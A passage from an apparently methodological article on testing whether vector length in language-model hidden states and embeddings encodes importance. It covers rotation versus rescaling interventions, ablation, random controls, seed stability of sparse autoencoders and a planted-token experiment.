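changes only its length. Rotating it towards a random perpendicular direction by an angle *θ*, where

cos *θ* = 1 − *δ*² / (2‖*h*‖²),

changes only its direction. If *h* has length 20 and *δ* is 5, the first change gives a length of 25 or 15, and the second is a rotation of 14.4 degrees.

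Moving a vector of length 200 by the same distance rotates it by only 1.4 degrees. A long vector can therefore seem robust only because the change was small relative to its length. Researchers comparing long vectors with ordinary ones should also change their lengths by equal percentages and rotate them by equal angles.

Changes that move states the same distance at one layer can leave them at different distances from their original positions at a later layer. In Pythia-410M, after changes of size 5 in eight middle layers, rotated states were 123.8 from their original positions at the last layer, while rescaled states were 38.9 away. Rotation does more damage partly because of this growth in distance, which Vardhan and Teja count as a real difference in how the network responds to the two kinds of error.

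Another test is to swap lengths or directions between tokens, which uses only lengths that the model really produces. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) did this with the hidden states of random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths, measured by KL divergence. This ratio overstates the difference, because swapping directions also moves the vectors farther. For two perpendicular vectors of lengths 20 and 25, swapping lengths moves each by 5, while swapping directions moves them by about 28 and 35. Still, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also found that rotating one component of the residual stream disrupted predictions far more than shrinking it.

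The test has to measure an outcome specific to the concept. When Aparin and Gaintseva lengthened strongly steered hidden states, perplexity improved but the steered concept barely changed. A researcher who had measured only perplexity might have concluded that length encoded the concept. In the invented example, shortening " therefore" should harm mathematical answers more than it harms ordinary text, and more than making the same change to matched tokens harms those answers.

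#### Staying close to real states

An intervention can also produce a vector that the model would never produce itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's hidden states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the origin. They found that three common intervention methods also moved hidden states in real networks away from those the networks normally produce.

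Some edits that move a state outside its natural range are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate pathways the model doesn't normally use, and the result can look like confirmation of the hypothesis. The GPT-J experiments that made the vector for " broccoli" about 70 times its normal length may have this problem. Researchers should therefore keep length changes within the range that occurs naturally at that layer and position, and report how far the edited states are from real ones. For changes of direction, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves along the curved surface on which the model's states lie instead of in a straight line.

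#### Ablation

The last intervention removes the vector or the concept. Replacing a token's embedding with the average embedding of matched tokens is better than replacing it with zero, which is far from any input the model was trained on. The researcher should replace every occurrence of the token in the problem, because the model may recover the word from another mention.

To remove a concept from a hidden state, researchers often delete the direction that a probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this may not remove the information. For example, a state might store the same value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), while the probe reads only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can read *y* perfectly. Performance collapses if the rest of the network reads the first coordinate and doesn't change if it reads the second, so neither result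 shows whether the model depends on *y*.

Jiang tested this on small models trained on tasks with known internal variables, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In one model, a probe was 98.7% accurate before the first deletion, and a new probe was 98.8% accurate after it. Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance. In two pretrained models, this removed 71% and 89% of task accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 3%. Some of these representations had looked irrelevant under the first method.

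Random controls should match the deleted directions in both number and variance, because deleting a direction along which the states hardly vary has little effect, whatever it encodes. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares random labels with random directions as controls and finds that the two controls differ more in spread than in average. The researcher therefore needs many random vectors to see how much their effects vary.

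Without such a control, a result can be hard to interpret. Chang and colleagues transplanted whole chains of latent tokens from one problem into another. Only 2.5% of answers changed, but 48.3% of the transplants pushed the model towards the other problem's answer, so they describe the result as an effective transfer of a reasoning plan. Transplanting written reasoning had the same effect in 30.0% of cases. Transplanting random latent tokens of the same length would have shown how much of the 48.3% required a plan.

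### 7. Repeat it, and plant a concept

A result from one training run may not recur in another. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained sparse autoencoders repeatedly on the same model, changing only the random seed, and ranked features by how much deleting each one raised the model's loss. In the most affected models, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. In GPT-2, deleting a single feature could raise perplexity by 17%, yet most such features depended on the seed.

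Very long hidden states caused this by putting between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along one direction in the models tested. An autoencoder can build that one large component from many different combinations of features, and deleting one member of a combination unbalances the others and damages the model. After Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. Leaving out the first token removed the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, where that direction's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

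The length of a feature's vector isn't evidence of its importance, because training usually fixes that length. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), for example, resets every feature vector to length 1. But the length of the hidden state affects which features become active, since a standard autoencoder scores each feature by a dot product. Naihin and Stambler compared a standard autoencoder with one that scores features mainly by cosine similarity. Of the standard autoencoder's 64,450 active features, 55,789 had no counterpart in the other. These unmatched features appear to detect length more than content, since 86% of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest hidden states.

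A language model rated about 20% of the features in each dictionary as interpretable, so rating features one at a time did not reveal the problem. A stricter test, in which the single best feature had to identify a labelled concept, did reveal it. Average accuracy was 66.7% for the standard dictionary and 81.3% for the cosine dictionary. However, the standard dictionary did better on sentiment, and the cosine dictionary lost its advantage in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm. Vector length may carry useful information in those cases.

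To test the invented claim, the researcher should train several copies of a small model with different seeds and check whether the same tokens end up with long embeddings. If saved checkpoints show that the embedding of " therefore" reaches its final length long before the model can solve any problems, its length probably has little to do with solving them. The pattern should also appear in other model families, including some trained with a different optimiser, since Coupled Adam reversed the relationship between norm and frequency.

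The most decisive test uses a model trained on text in which the researcher has determined which tokens matter. The text could include 40 made-up tokens that appear in equally varied contexts. Twenty are keys, each of which determines the correct answer at the end of a passage, and twenty are decoys that affect nothing. Half of each group appears 100 times as often as the other half. If embedding length reflects importance, the keys should have longer embeddings than the decoys at both frequencies. If it reflects only frequency, length will differ between common and rare tokens but not between keys and decoys.

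### Reading the results

| Outcome | What it implies |
|---|---|
| The vector is no longer than the longest in the random null | Its length needs no special explanation |
| The link with importance disappears among tokens of equal frequency | Length reflects how often the token occurs |
| The long vectors nearly coincide after centring | They share a large component and are not distinct |
| Raters find as many themes in matched ordinary vectors | The decoded list is not evidence of a special concept |
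| Setting the vector to zero is destructive, but an average from other texts works as well | The network uses it as a constant |
| Changing direction alters the concept, and changing length does not | The direction encodes the concept |
| Changing length affects all text about equally | Length affects general processing, not this concept |
| The result disappears with another seed | It was an accident of training |
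| Length predicts importance after matching, but changing it has no effect | Length is a by-product that can help find important tokens |
| Length predicts importance after matching, and changing it changes the token's influence as predicted | The model uses length to represent importance |

Only the last outcome would show that the claim about " therefore" is right. Among tokens of equal frequency and type, those with longer embeddings would have to matter more for mathematical answers, with a partial correlation of perhaps 0.3 in a part of the vocabulary the researcher had not yet examined. The researcher would then swap embedding lengths between these tokens and their matched partners while keeping every direction fixed. The tokens with shortened embeddings should lose influence on the answers, and their partners should gain it. The swap should affect ordinary text much less, and random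 changes of the same size should also have much smaller effects. The result would have to recur across seeds and model families, and the planted keys would have to grow longer than the decoys.

If the partial correlation remained but the swap had no effect, a long embedding would still be a useful clue that a token matters for mathematics, but the model would not be using the length.
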